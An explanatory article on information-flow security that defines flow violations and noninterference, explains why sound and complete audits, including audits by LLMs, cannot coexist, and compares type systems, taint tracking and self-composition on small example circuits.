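# Soundness and completeness in LLM security audits: what passing tests on known vulnerabilities does and does not show

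## What is a flow violation?

A flow violation is a security flaw in which data from one place influences another place that it should not. Security audits look for flaws that an attacker could use, in a program's code or a chip's design. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can do audits by reading the code and listing the flaws they find. Any auditor, human or machine, can miss a real flaw or report one that doesn't exist. If an audit lists no flaws, the code may be clean or the auditor may have overlooked something. Judging that result requires knowing what "no flaw" means, and for flow violations, which are a large family of flaws, the meaning is exact enough to write as a formula.

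### Source, sink and policy

Three terms describe a flow violation. The *source* is where protected or untrusted data enters the system. The *sink* is the place that this data must not reach or influence. The *policy* is the rule that determines which influences are forbidden.

A web page that looks up internet domain names might paste whatever the visitor types after `nslookup`, a standard lookup tool, and pass the whole line to the shell, the part of the operating system that runs typed commands. MITRE's *CWE-78*, an entry in the American non-profit's catalogue of weaknesses, describes a visitor who types a domain name followed by `; /bin/ls -l`. A Unix shell treats the semicolon as the end of a command, so the server does the lookup and then lists its own files for the visitor. The visitor could also delete files this way. The source is the visitor's text and the sink is the command line.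 Because the lookup needs that text, the policy must allow it as an argument to `nslookup` but not let it determine which programs run. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* (2025), a ranking based on flaws that attackers have exploited in practice, puts this weakness first, with 20 vulnerabilities.

The hardware counterpart is a secret key that reaches an output pin. A direct wire from key to pin would be easy to spot. MITRE's *CWE-1431* illustrates a less obvious version with a small encryption circuit that scrambles a 128-bit block in ten rounds, mixing in key material each time. A register holds the block between rounds, and one line of the design connects that register permanently to the output port. After the tenth round, the port carries the finished ciphertext, which outsiders are allowed to see. Before that, it carries half-scrambled data, from which an attacker might recover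 the secrets. The repair changes that line so that the port carries the register's content only when a signal marks the result as final, and zero otherwise. According to the Kastner Research Group's *Putting a Name to a Face*, researchers found the weakness in OpenTitan, an open-source design for a security chip, noticed that MITRE's catalogue had no entry for it, and wrote one, which MITRE released in April 2025.

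In the encryption circuit, the source and sink are the same before and after the repair. The key influences the output port in both designs, because a ciphertext that didn't depend on the key would be useless. Only the policy distinguishes the bad design from the good one. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (Denning and Denning, 1977) defines the policy separately, as a set of security classes (say, confidential and nonconfidential), a relation listing which class may flow into which, and an assignment of every variable or file to a class. Without a policy, an auditor can describe flows but has no basis for calling any of them a violation.

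The two cases also run in opposite directions. In the chip, secret data must not get out, which is a matter of confidentiality. In the web page, untrusted data must not get in, which is a matter of integrity. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, a survey of the field, credit the computer scientist Kenneth Biba with the observation that the second is the mirror image of the first, so that the same analysis of flows can serve both. (The mirror isn't perfect, as they note: a program can ruin the integrity of its data with no outside influence, simply by computing it wrongly.)

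### Explicit and implicit flows

The simplest route from source to sink is a copy. Smith's *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* gives the one-line program `leak = secret`, where anyone may read `leak`. This is an explicit flow. An implicit flow goes through a decision instead. Smith's next example sets `leak` to 0 if the secret is even and to 1 if it is odd. Both assignments write constants, yet `leak` ends up holding the secret's last bit.

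Implicit flows can be stranger than that. Denning and Denning use this fragment, in which x is a secret that is either 0 or 1:

`y := 1; if x = 0 then y := 0`

When x is 1, the program skips the branch and its assignment, so y keeps the value 1. This means y equals x in both cases. Sabelfeld and Myers point out that a monitor watching the program run has no assignment to check when the branch is skipped, yet the information still leaks. To catch the leak, the monitor would need to account for the path the program did not take.

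A secret can also leak through the time a computation takes, without touching any public variable. The textbook case, which *Bringing Hardware Security Education to All* (2026) turns into a laboratory exercise, is a password check that compares characters one by one and stops at the first mismatch. The check always returns the correct answer, but a guess with the right first letter takes slightly longer to fail than one with the wrong first letter, so an attacker who can time the check precisely can find the password letter by letter. Timing attacks on cryptography go back to 1996, when Paul Kocher showed that careful measurements of running time could recover secret keys from RSA and other systems (*DALC-CT*, 2026).

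The usual defence is a coding discipline called constant-time programming. *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates* (2025) gives the standard rule that no branch condition and no memory access may depend on a secret. Code can follow that rule and still leak. In *KyberSlash*, Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues (2025) found two timing flaws in implementations of Kyber, an encryption scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, including the official reference code. The leak came from a line that divides a secret number by a public one. The line has no branch and no secret-dependent memory access, but Bernstein and colleagues found that on various processors the number of clock cycles a division takes varies with the numbers involved. *KyberSlash* reports that an attacker could recover secret keys within minutes through one flaw and within a few hours through the other.

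Whether a program leaks thus depends partly on what the attacker can see. Sabelfeld and Myers list other channels besides time, including power consumption, whether a program ever finishes, and whether it uses up the memory. They conclude that a system protects confidential information only relative to a model of what attackers can observe. Any exact definition of a leak therefore has to include such a model.

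### Noninterference

The standard definition goes by the name of noninterference. Write p for the public inputs of a system, s for the secret ones, and O(p, s) for everything that a public observer sees when the system runs on them. Noninterference holds if

**for every p and for all s and s′: O(p, s) = O(p, s′).**

The formula requires that, when the public inputs are fixed, no change to the secret changes what the observer sees. It covers both explicit and implicit flows because it doesn't specify how the secret affects the observation. If the attacker can time the program, O includes the running time, and the password check fails the requirement even if its yes-or-no answer is left out of O.

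*Efficient Hardware Information-Flow Tracking for Pre-Silicon Security Testing* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same condition for circuits and extends it to circuits that run over many clock cycles. Two input sequences of any length that agree on the public inputs at every cycle must leave the sink with the same value at the end.

The formula expresses the strictest policy, no influence at all, and most useful systems violate it somewhere. A login page, for example, has to respond differently to the right password. One way to fit the formula to a looser policy is to choose a suitable O. For the encryption circuit, O can be the output port *before* the result is final. The faulty design then violates noninterference, and the repaired one satisfies it because its port shows zero whatever the key. For the web page, s can be the visitor's text and O the list of programs that the shell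 starts. An ordinary domain name starts only `nslookup`, while the same name with the semicolon and the extra command starts `nslookup` and `ls`. The two runs produce different observations, so the page violates the policy.

(The formula also assumes that the inputs fix the output. With randomness it needs changing. Smith discusses a program in which one thread writes the secret, a number from 1 to 100, into a public variable, while another thread writes a random number from the same range there. Every final value is possible whatever the secret is, which sounds safe. But if a coin flip decides which thread goes first, the variable ends up holding the secret slightly more than half the time.)

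Unlike most properties one might check about a program, noninterference concerns pairs of executions. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) gives the original definition, for a machine that several users share. The definition compares a run on a sequence of commands with a hypothetical run on the same sequence from which one group's commands have been deleted. That group doesn't interfere with another if, for every sequence, the second group would see the same output in both runs.

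Clarkson and Schneider explain in *Hyperproperties* (2009) why the second run is necessary. Some security rules apply to one execution at a time. Their example is a ban on writing to the network after reading from a file, where a complete record of one run shows whether that run broke the rule. But under noninterference, whether a run is acceptable depends on what the system does in *other* runs, so even a complete record of one run can't settle it. They call such requirements hyperproperties, meaning properties of the whole set of a system's possible executions. Noninterference in the form above belongs to a comparatively tractable group that one can refute "by observing two finite traces", a phrase they take from Tachio Terauchi and Alex Aiken.

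### A circuit that leaks one bit

A small example makes this concrete, and it is simple enough to carry through the later arguments. A circuit holds a 128-bit secret key k and receives a 32-bit public input x. It outputs x + 1, with one exception. When x equals the hexadecimal number 0xDEADC0DE, it outputs bit 0 of the key:

`y = (x == 0xDEADC0DE) ? k[0] : x + 1`

The source is k, the sink is the output y, and the policy is plain noninterference: the key must not influence y at all. (Hardware Trojans, circuits that someone hides in a design on purpose, often wait for a rare trigger in the same way.) Here are two runs:

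| | Public input x | Key k | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0xDEADC0DE | all 128 bits 0 | 0 |
| Run B | 0xDEADC0DE | bit 0 is 1, the rest 0 | 1 |

The inputs to the two runs differ only in the key, but the outputs are different, which proves the violation. Anyone with a simulator can quickly repeat the runs to confirm this, without knowing how the circuit works inside, who found the runs, or how.

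Run B alone would not prove that the circuit leaks the key. An observer who expects x + 1 would see 1 instead of 0xDEADC0DF and rightly suspect a bug. But a circuit that *always* outputs 1 for this input would give the same result without revealing anything about the key. The observer needs run A to distinguish the two circuits.

A tester who doesn't know about the trigger might try inputs at random. Only one of the 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values of x triggers the leak, so a million random inputs have about a 0.02% chance of including it. The tester would need about three billion inputs for an even chance. Even when an input hits the trigger, if the tester compares the outputs for two randomly chosen keys, the keys agree in bit 0 half the time and the outputs match. More than 99.9% of such tests of a million inputs would therefore show no difference, even though the circuit leaks.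 In its entry on the encryption circuit, MITRE similarly warns that simulation can miss the weakness if the tests never put the design into the state where it shows.

A circuit this small can be run a few billion times, so a tester could try every value of x with two keys, one all zeros and one all ones. That would catch the leak above, but not a variant that outputs 1 when bits 0 and 1 of the key differ and 0 when they agree, because those bits agree in both test keys. Trying every key as well would catch any leak. The tester would only need to compare each key with one fixed reference key, since two outputs that both equal a third equal each other. But that would still take 2¹⁶⁰ runs, or about 10⁴⁸, which no computer will ever finish.

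### Presence and absence

A single pair of runs that differs therefore proves that a circuit has a flow violation, because the claim is only that such a pair exists. The claim that a circuit has no flow violation is about all pairs, so matching pairs prove it only if they cover the full 10⁴⁸ runs, since any untested pair might differ.

We can still prove that no violation exists. If we remove the exception from the circuit, so that it outputs only x + 1, the key no longer appears in the expression for y, so changing the key can't change y. This argument covers every pair without running any of them. For real designs, with thousands of interacting parts, the argument is far longer and a program has to construct it, for instance by reasoning about two copies of the design side by side or by tracking labels from the source towards the sink. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SLED-IFV*, report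 hardware proofs of this kind that were still unfinished after twelve hours of computation, until they found a better way to break up the problem.

An LLM auditor that names the trigger value and two keys has settled the question for this circuit, however it found them, because anyone can check the two runs. A clean report, which lists no violation, contains no pair to check. It looks the same whether the auditor followed every path from the key to the output or skimmed past the line containing 0xDEADC0DE.

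## What do "sound" and "complete" promise?

The value of a clean report therefore depends on the auditor that produced it. Researchers in static analysis, which examines code without running it, call an auditor sound if it never misses a violation and complete if it never raises a false alarm.

### Two set inclusions

Both guarantees compare two sets of places in a program. NIST, the American standards institute, calls a place where a weakness might occur a site. For flaws in the flow of data, NIST's *SATE V Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria*, the rules of a public trial for static analysers, count every connected pair of a source and a sink as one site. For a given program and policy, let V be the set of sites with a real violation and R the set of sites that the auditor reports. The auditor is

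**sound if V ⊆ R for every program, and complete if R ⊆ V for every program.**

(A ⊆ B means that everything in A is also in B.) A site in V but not in R is a miss, and a site in R but not in V is a false alarm.

A clean report means that R is empty. If the auditor is sound, V is contained in R, so V is also empty and the program has no violations. A complete auditor can return a clean report on a program with many violations, because the empty set is contained in every V. Completeness is useful when the auditor reports something, since the reported violation must be real.

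Either guarantee is easy to achieve alone. An auditor that flags every site without reading the code is sound, and one that never flags anything is complete. The circuit with the hidden trigger has one site, the pair of k and y. The flag-everything auditor catches that leak, but it also flags the repaired circuit, which outputs x + 1 and leaks nothing. Soundness is therefore useful only if the auditor also clears much of the clean code. To exclude tools that are sound only because they clear nothing, NIST's rules required a tool to reach definite findings for 60% of the buggy sites or 60% of the non-buggy ones on at least one test case.

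The definitions also assume a whole program. A function that hands its argument to the shell is harmless if every caller passes a fixed, safe command, but dangerous if any caller passes a visitor's text. *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?* (2026) points out that a language model usually sees only a fragment like this function, which could belong to more than one program. Until someone states what the unseen code may do, V is not well defined, and neither is the claim that an auditor found all of it.

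### Recall and precision

Recall and precision turn the two inclusions into fractions. With bars for the number of members in a set, and V ∩ R for the violations that the auditor reports,

**recall = |V ∩ R| / |V| and precision = |V ∩ R| / |R|.**

Suppose a program has 1,000 sites, and 10 of them have real violations. Four invented auditors might do as follows:

| Auditor | Reports | Real violations among them | Recall | Precision |
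|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 1,000 | 10 | 100% | 1% |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% | undefined (0/0) |
| Cautious | 200 | 10 | 100% | 5% |
| Selective | 10 | 8 | 80% | 80% |

A sound auditor has 100% recall on every program that contains a violation, and a complete one has 100% precision whenever it reports anything. But a perfect score on one program doesn't show that an auditor is sound or complete. The cautious auditor has 100% recall on this program, which could be because it is sound or because of luck.

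To see how far apart the two can be, imagine an auditor that simply searches for lines containing both `==` and the name of a secret key. It catches the leak in the example circuit. It would also score 100% recall on a hundred other circuits whose leaks all have that form. But a designer can write the same circuit another way:

`y = (x ^ 0xDEADC0DE) ? x + 1 : k[0]`

The `^` operator compares two numbers bit by bit and gives zero only if they are equal, and the `?` treats any other result as true. The new line behaves the same as the old one for every x and k, but it contains no `==`, so the auditor returns a clean report.

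The score on the hundred circuits was a correct measurement, but soundness is a claim about every circuit, including those nobody has written yet. One miss refutes that claim, and no number of detections can prove it, though a well-chosen sample can support a statistical estimate of recall. Similarly, under NIST's rules, a tool enters the trial because its makers claim it is sound, and a single incorrect finding disqualifies it. The trial can show that the claim is false, but the reason to believe it has to come from how the tool works.

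Even the measurement needs a correct V, which in a test is a list that somebody compiled. Black and Walia (2020), in *SATE VI Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria*, describe a later round of the trial, in which two analysers, Astrée and Frama-C with its Eva plug-in, met the criteria. Black and Walia went through the tools' output and found thousands of mistakes in the list of known errors that came with Juliet, one of the test suites. If such a list includes an error that isn't in the code, an auditor that correctly doesn't report it will have a lower measured recall.

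### Why writers use the words in opposite ways

The literature also uses "sound" to mean the absence of false alarms. Smaragdakis, in *From Soundiness to Soundness*, traces the confusion to a definition that both camps share. An analysis is sound if all its claims are true, just as a logic is sound if it proves only true theorems. But different analyses make different claims. A verifier's claim is "there is no violation here", so a sound verifier misses no violations. A bug finder's claim is "this is a violation", so a sound bug finder raises no false alarms. The meaning of completeness switches too, so, as Smaragdakis puts it, "a sound verifier is a complete bug finder".

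The *Workshop on the Evaluation of Software Defect Detection Tools* (2005) opened with a "Discussion on Soundness" of two papers that used the term in these two senses. In *The soundness of bugs is what matters (position statement)*, Godefroid (2005) used "sound bugs" for bugs that can really occur, and urged researchers to look for those. Xie, Naik and colleagues, in *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, took soundness to be the ability to detect all errors of a certain class.

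Peter O'Hearn's incorrectness logic, published in 2020, gave the bug finder's sense of "sound" a formal basis. It is a counterpart to Tony Hoare's 1969 logic, which proves statements of the form {P} c {Q}: if the command c starts in a state that satisfies P and finishes, the final state satisfies Q. Q is an over-approximation because it may include states that the program never reaches, so if Q contains no bad state, the program can't end in one. O'Hearn's statements, [P] c [Q], reverse the inclusion, so every state in Q must be one that the program can reach from P. Q may omit some reachable states, but if it contains a bad state, the bug is real.

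The lecture slides *Program analysis* (Bruni and Gori, 2024) give an example that starts with y = 0 and runs "if x is even, set y to 42". In O'Hearn's logic, the result "y = 42" is wrong because it includes the state with x = 1 and y = 42, which the program never reaches. The result "y = 42 and x is even" is right in O'Hearn's logic but wrong in Hoare's, because an odd x leaves y at 0. The slides also repeat O'Hearn's summary that a proof of correctness must cover every path but can leave out details along each one, while a proof of a bug can leave out whole paths but must keep the details along those that remain. In the example circuit, one value of x and two exact keys prove the leak. A proof that the repaired circuit is clean must cover every x but can leave out the value of the key.

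A guarantee against false alarms also depends on assumptions. Facebook's RacerD looks for data races, bugs in which two threads use the same memory at the same time and at least one writes to it. *A True Positives Theorem for a Static Race Detector* (Gorogiannis, O'Hearn and Sergey, 2019) proves that an idealised version of RacerD never reports a race that doesn't exist, and calls this a soundness theorem. The proof covers Java programs without recursion, among other restrictions. It also treats every condition in the code as if it could go either way, so a race inside a branch that the program never takes counts as real.

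The conflict continues in work on LLMs. *Finding Vulnerabilities via LLM-Augmented Semantics-Aware Type-Checking* (2026) lists "completeness" among its design goals and explains it as not flagging vulnerable code as safe, "i.e., high recall". That is the opposite of the definition above, and it turns a guarantee into a matter of degree. NIST uses the terms in a third way. NIST allows a tool to leave a site undecided, so "sound" means that every verdict the tool gives, buggy or safe, is correct, and "complete" means that it gives a verdict on every site. For tools that only issue warnings, NIST's *SATE VI Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria* (2017) counts each site without a warning as a verdict of "safe" and checks that none of those sites is buggy, which is the same condition as V ⊆ R.

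Someone who relies on a clean audit report trusts that the audit missed nothing, as they would with a program verifier. The definitions used in verification are therefore the useful ones for audits. A sound audit misses no vulnerabilities, and a complete audit raises no false alarms.

### Why no auditor has both for every program

The two trivial auditors each have one guarantee. An auditor with both would make R equal to V for every program. No auditor that always finishes can do that. The proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer it correctly for all programs.

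Take any program M that needs no input, and wrap it like this:

`run M and discard its output; then print the secret`

M has no access to the secret. If M halts, the wrapped program then prints the secret, so two runs with different secrets print different things. If M runs forever, the wrapped program prints nothing, whatever the secret is. The wrapped program therefore leaks the secret if and only if M halts.

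Suppose an auditor that always finishes and is both sound and complete is given the wrapped program. If it reports a leak, the leak is real because the auditor is complete, so M halts. If it returns a clean report, there is no leak because the auditor is sound, so M runs forever. The auditor would solve the halting problem for every M. Turing showed that no algorithm can do this, so no such auditor exists.

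One can also construct a program that defeats a particular auditor. Let Q be a program that contains a copy of the auditor, runs it on Q's own source code, and prints the secret only if the report is clean. (Q can do this because a program can reproduce its own source code.) If the auditor's report on Q is clean, Q prints the secret and the auditor has missed a leak. If the auditor reports a leak, Q prints nothing and the report is a false alarm. The construction works for any auditor that is itself a program, always finishes, and gives the same answer each time.

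The same limit applies beyond leaks. Young's course notes on program analysis use the same kind of reduction to show that no program can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they are equivalent. In 1951, Henry Gordon Rice proved more generally that no program can decide any property of what programs compute, except trivial properties that all programs have or none have.

An auditor can avoid the theorem's limit if it doesn't always have to finish. It could run the program on more and more pairs of inputs, for more and more steps, and stop when two runs differ. It would eventually find every leak that two finite runs can expose and never raise a false alarm. But on a clean program it would search forever and never report that the program is clean.

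Rice's theorem rules out a general procedure that works for every program, but it doesn't prevent anyone from proving that one particular program is clean. A static analyser can search for such a proof and stop after a while. It stays sound if it reports every site it couldn't resolve, though some of those reports will be false alarms, and it may miss violations if it leaves them out.

### Finite circuits

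Turing's argument depends on programs being able to use unlimited memory. A circuit has a fixed number of registers and therefore finitely many states, so an auditor that tries everything will eventually finish. The 10⁴⁸ runs from the earlier example would always give a correct verdict on that circuit, but they would take too long to carry out. *On the Decidability of Model-Checking Information Flow Properties* shows that, for one family of properties related to noninterference, a program can check any finite-state system, but no program can check every system that also has a stack of unlimited depth.

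For finite systems, the obstacle is computing time. *The Complexity of Intransitive Noninterference*, by Eggert, van der Meyden and colleagues, shows that checking Goguen and Meseguer's form of noninterference takes time polynomial in the number of states. But each additional register bit can double the number of states, and a 128-bit key register alone has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values.

An auditor can avoid listing the states by turning the question into a logical formula. *Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) does this for programs whose variables are all true or false. It pairs the program with a renamed copy and writes a formula that is true when the two copies receive the same public inputs but produce different outputs. The program satisfies noninterference if the formula can never be true. A solver can check the example circuit quickly because it can work out that the two outputs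 differ only when x equals 0xDEADC0DE, without trying the other four billion values.

Checking noninterference isn't always quick, and the same work explains why. Any logical formula φ can be turned into a program that takes φ's variables and one more bit, H, as secret inputs and outputs "φ and H". If φ can never be true, the output is always false and nothing leaks. If some values make φ true, the output for those values equals H, so the program leaks H. A fast check for noninterference would therefore also be a fast way to tell whether a given formula can be true, and every known method for that takes exponential time on some formulas. The unfinished hardware proofs that Dai and colleagues report ran into this sort of long running time, not the limit set by Rice's theorem.

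### The case for unsound bug finders

Given these drawbacks, a tool without the guarantee may be the better choice. Xie and colleagues complain that people sometimes dismiss bug finders as unsound without asking how well they work. They propose weighing three things instead: the bugs that a tool misses, the computing time it needs, and the time that users spend on it. Soundness reduces missed bugs but tends to increase both computing time and users' time, because a sound analyser has to warn whenever it can't rule out a bug.

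The invented auditors in the table show how this can happen. Suppose the cautious auditor really is sound, and a developer has time to read 50 reports. If the developer reads 50 of its 200 reports, chosen at random, they can expect to find two or three of the ten violations. Reading all 10 of the selective auditor's reports would take a fifth of the time and turn up eight violations.

There is also evidence that tools can be useful without a proof behind them. Gorogiannis and colleagues report that Facebook's developers fixed more than 2,500 data races found by RacerD before anyone had proved a theorem about the tool. Programming languages have a similar history. Xie and colleagues recount that C and C++ deliberately had unsound type systems because a sound one seemed too slow and awkward to use, and that Java, the first widely used language with a type system meant to be sound, arrived only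 in the mid-1990s.

Some of the argument applies poorly to security. In a talk on their theorem, Gorogiannis and colleagues showed a bug that occurs only when a variable has one very unlikely value, 0xDEADC0DE, and imagined the developer's response to the warning: "Go away, that never happens!" That response is reasonable for an ordinary bug, but an attacker chooses the input and, knowing the value, can send it every time. Xie and colleagues expect sound analysis to be adopted where a single missed bug could be catastrophic, and they name security-critical code as a likely place. They also expect most sound tools to ask programmers for annotations, since a little extra information can turn an undecidable problem into an easy one.

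More importantly, the case for unsound tools is that they find bugs, but a clean report is supposed to certify that there are none. Suppose the developers fix the eight violations that the selective auditor found, dismiss its two false alarms and run it again. It may well report nothing new, even though two violations remain in the program. The cautious auditor creates far more work. After the developers have fixed all ten violations, it still lists 190 sites, and someone has to show that each is a false alarm. But once they have done that correctly, the program has no violations left.

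## How does a sound analysis rule out flow violations, and at what cost?

A sound analyser has to account for every possible execution of a program, which it can do by tracking something simpler than the program's actual data. A security type system gives each variable a label and checks the program's text against a few rules. Gate-level tracking adds a bit to every wire of a circuit to record whether a secret may have influenced it. Self-composition places two copies of a design side by side and tries to prove that their outputs always match. All three methods catch the circuit that outputs a bit of its key when x equals 0xDEADC0DE, but they differ in how much clean code they wrongly flag and how long they take.

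### Labels in a type system

The method that Denning and Denning published in 1977 is simple enough to run inside a compiler. Suppose there are two classes, low (L) for public data and high (H) for secrets, and information may flow from L to H but not back. The programmer labels each variable L or H. Constants are L. An expression takes the highest label among its parts, so `x + 1` is L if `x` is L, and `x + k` is H if `k` is H. An assignment passes only if information may flow from the expression's label to the variable's label.

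That rule handles copies. For implicit flows, the compiler also checks that the label of a condition is allowed to flow into every variable assigned in the branches. A branch on a secret may not assign anything to a public variable, not even a constant. The compiler therefore rejects the earlier fragment `y := 1; if x = 0 then y := 0`, where x is secret and y is public. Unlike a monitor, the compiler checks the branch whether or not the program would run it.

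The leaking circuit looks like this as a program, with k0 for bit 0 of the key:

`if x = 0xDEADC0DE then y := k0 else y := x + 1`

Here x and y are L and k0 is H. The condition is L, so it causes no violation, and the second branch assigns an L expression to an L variable. The first branch assigns an H expression to an L variable, so the compiler rejects the program without having to determine which x leads to the leak. It would still reject the program if the comparison used `^` instead of `==`, because an expression's label depends on which variables occur in it and not on how it combines them.

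Volpano, Smith and Irvine (1996), in *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis*, recast these rules as a type system and proved that they catch every flow violation in a small programming language. Their theorem is that if a well-typed program, meaning one that passes all the rules, finishes from two starting memories that agree on every low (public) variable, the final memories also agree on every low variable. This is noninterference, with the final values of the low variables as the observation O.

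The proof works through the program one construct at a time. When a well-typed program assigns to a low variable, the assigned expression contains only low variables, which agree in the two runs, so both runs write the same value. When the program branches on a secret, the two runs may take different branches, but neither branch assigns to a low variable, so the low variables still agree. Loops work similarly. The proof covers all pairs of runs without having to examine each pair separately.

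Volpano and colleagues object that some earlier soundness proofs assumed what they should have shown. Those proofs started from a modified language in which every value carries a label at run time, updated by the same rules whose correctness was in doubt. Their 1996 proof uses the ordinary meaning of the language, without labels. Snelting and Wasserrab later published a computer-checked proof for a simple language with loops and no threads, in *A Correctness Proof for the Volpano/Smith Security Typing System* (2008).

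### Taint bits in a circuit

Tiwari, Wassel and colleagues (2009) tracked information flow through individual logic gates in *Complete Information Flow Tracking from the Gates Up*. In a circuit, a branch is a component that selects one of two inputs, and the condition is another wire into that component. Tracking every wire therefore covers implicit flows without a separate rule.

Each wire a gets a companion bit aᵗ, its taint, which is 1 if a secret may have influenced a. Extra logic next to each gate computes the taint of the output. For an AND gate, y = a·b, Fan and colleagues give a conservative formula and a precise one, where · means "and" and + means "or":

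**conservative: yᵗ = aᵗ + bᵗ**

**precise: yᵗ = aᵗ·bᵗ + aᵗ·b + a·bᵗ**

The conservative formula taints the output whenever either input is tainted. The precise formula also uses the input values. If a is a public 0, the output is 0 whatever b is, so a secret on b can't affect it, and the precise formula leaves the output untainted.

In the leaking circuit, a comparison produces a bit s, which is 1 only when x equals 0xDEADC0DE. The lowest bit of the output is

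`(s AND k[0]) OR (NOT s AND lowest bit of x + 1)`

The key bits start with taint 1 and x with taint 0, so s is untainted too. The key enters at the first AND gate, where the precise formula reduces to s, so the taint passes through only if x is the trigger. The conservative formula gives a taint of 1 for every x.

Engineers often use taint bits during simulation, running the design on test inputs and watching whether the output becomes tainted. One run on the trigger value taints the output whatever the key is, whereas comparing the outputs for two random keys misses the leak half the time. But with the precise formula, someone still has to try the trigger value, which random inputs will almost certainly miss. A clean simulation covers only the inputs tested. Fan and colleagues ran 200,000 tests of 50 random instructions each on six open-source processor designs and found no timing leak.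 They correctly conclude that the processors satisfy the property "for these tests".

An analysis can cover every input by treating the taint logic as part of the circuit and proving that the output's taint bit can never become 1. On the leaking circuit, the proof fails and the solver returns x = 0xDEADC0DE as a counterexample. On the repaired circuit, which computes only x + 1, the proof is immediate because no tainted wire leads to the output. Tan, Gaonkar and colleagues (2026) point out in *SecIC3* that such a proof guarantees noninterference, but a failed proof may be a false alarm.

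Tracking in hardware can also detect timing leaks, which Denning and Denning excluded from their method along with power consumption and noise. A clocked circuit typically has a signal that rises when a result is ready. If a secret affects how long the computation takes, it affects the cycle in which that signal rises, so an analyser can use the signal as the sink. *Hardware Information Flow Tracking*, a survey by Hu, Ardeshiricham and Kastner, lists timing side channels among the flaws this tracking detects.

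### Two copies side by side

Self-composition applies the earlier idea of pairing a program with a renamed copy to a whole design. The verifier makes two copies of the circuit, feeds the same x into both, lets their keys differ freely, and adds a comparison of the two outputs. The circuit satisfies noninterference if the outputs never differ. Tan and colleagues credit the construction to Gilles Barthe, Pedro D'Argenio and Tamara Rezk. Self-composition turns a question about two runs of one circuit into a question about one run of a larger circuit, which ordinary verification tools can handle.

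The leaking circuit has no memory, so a single solver query is enough to check it. Real designs have registers, and the outputs must match in every clock cycle, however long the circuit runs. A model checker, a program that proves such claims about systems with finitely many states, usually proves this by finding an invariant. This is a set of states of the doubled circuit that includes every starting state, that the circuit can't leave in one clock cycle, and in which the outputs always match. If such a set exists, the outputs match in every clock cycle.

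The standard algorithm for finding such an invariant, called IC3 or PDR, starts with overestimates of the states the circuit can reach within one cycle, two cycles and so on, and then trims them. When the latest estimate contains a state in which the outputs differ, the algorithm uses a solver to check whether any state in the previous estimate leads there. If none does, it removes the bad state, along with as many similar ones as it can. If one does, it tries to remove that predecessor first. A chain of predecessors that reaches back to a starting state shows a real leak and the inputs that cause it. When two successive estimates become the same, that estimate is the invariant.

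### Over-approximation and k XOR k

Each of these proofs replaces the design's real behaviours with a larger set that contains them. The type system treats every branch as one that could run, the taint logic includes every influence that a gate might pass on, and the invariant may include states that the circuit never reaches. This over-approximation, as in Hoare's logic, provides the guarantee, because if the larger set contains no violation, neither does the real one. But if the larger set does contain a violation, it may be one that the design never produces, which makes the report a false alarm.

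The simplest case is a circuit that combines a key bit with itself:

`y = k[0] ^ k[0]`

XOR gives 1 when its inputs differ and 0 when they agree, so y is always 0 and reveals nothing. A type system flags it anyway, because both parts of the expression are H, which makes the whole expression H, and y is public. Taint bits also raise a false alarm, even with an exact formula for every gate. Flipping one input of an XOR gate always flips its output, so the exact formula for XOR is aᵗ + bᵗ, which gives 1 here. The formula doesn't account for the fact that both inputs carry the same bit and always flip together. This pattern is common in real code, because compilers for x86 processors usually set a register to zero by XORing it with itself. Fan and colleagues describe the same problem with an AND gate whose inputs are c·d and (not c)·d. The output is always 0, but the taint bit still becomes 1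 when d is 1.

Self-composition has no trouble with k XOR k, because both copies output 0. The following table compares the methods on four small circuits, using proofs that cover all inputs and the precise taint formula:

| Output y | Does it leak? | Type labels | Taint proof | Self-composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(x == 0xDEADC0DE) ? k[0] : x + 1` | yes | flagged | flagged | flagged |
| `x + 1` | no | clean | clean | clean |
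| `(x == 1 && x == 2) ? k[0] : x + 1` | no | flagged | clean | clean |
| `x + 1 + (k[0] ^ k[0])` | no | flagged | flagged | clean |

The third circuit selects the key only if x equals both 1 and 2, which is impossible. Denning and Denning give a similar program, in which a forbidden assignment runs only if x = 0 and x ≠ 0 both hold. Their compiler rejects the program because it checks which flows the text specifies, not whether they can occur when the program runs. They chose this weaker test because an exact one would solve the halting problem.

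A soundness proof can also help reduce false alarms by showing that a rule is stricter than necessary. In the language of Volpano and colleagues, a branch on a secret may set up a temporary low variable with a different value on each side. Older rules would reject this apparent leak. The type system allows it, and the theorem still holds, because nothing inside the branch can copy the temporary variable into a low variable that outlives it.

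### What it costs

The main drawback of labels is false alarms, which can spread. Denning and Denning consider a library routine that has to accept data of any class. Its inputs must be labeled H, so its results are too, and a program that passes it only public numbers gets back an answer marked secret that it may not print. They propose restricting such routines to computing results from their inputs alone, so that the compiler can label each call's result according to the data passed in.

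Precise tracking of taint bits slows simulation. On the largest processor that Fan and colleagues tested, with 136,000 cells (basic components such as adders and selectors), the leading precise method made the design 5.81 times as large and the simulation about 144 times slower. Simpler formulas are safe as long as they err only towards false alarms, and *Imprecise Security* proposes introducing such errors selectively to save logic. But simpler formulas can slow the analysis even more. When Fan and colleagues used the crudest formula everywhere, the average slowdown across their processors was 67-fold, compared with 35-fold for the precise method, because the tool spent more than 70% of its time checking false alarms. They reduced the slowdown to less than twofold by starting with the crude formula and making it more precise only at the gates where false alarms arose.

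Self-composition is exact, so its drawback is almost entirely the time a proof takes. The number of states can already double with each register bit, and using two copies squares it, a problem known as state explosion. Model checkers avoid visiting the states one by one, but they may need very many facts to exclude the bad ones. In an example from Tan and colleagues, the standard algorithm has to exclude two kinds of mismatch per bit, or 64 in total, to prove that two copies of a 32-bit register always hold the same value. They added a single bit that means "these two registers differ", which lets the algorithm exclude all the mismatches at once.

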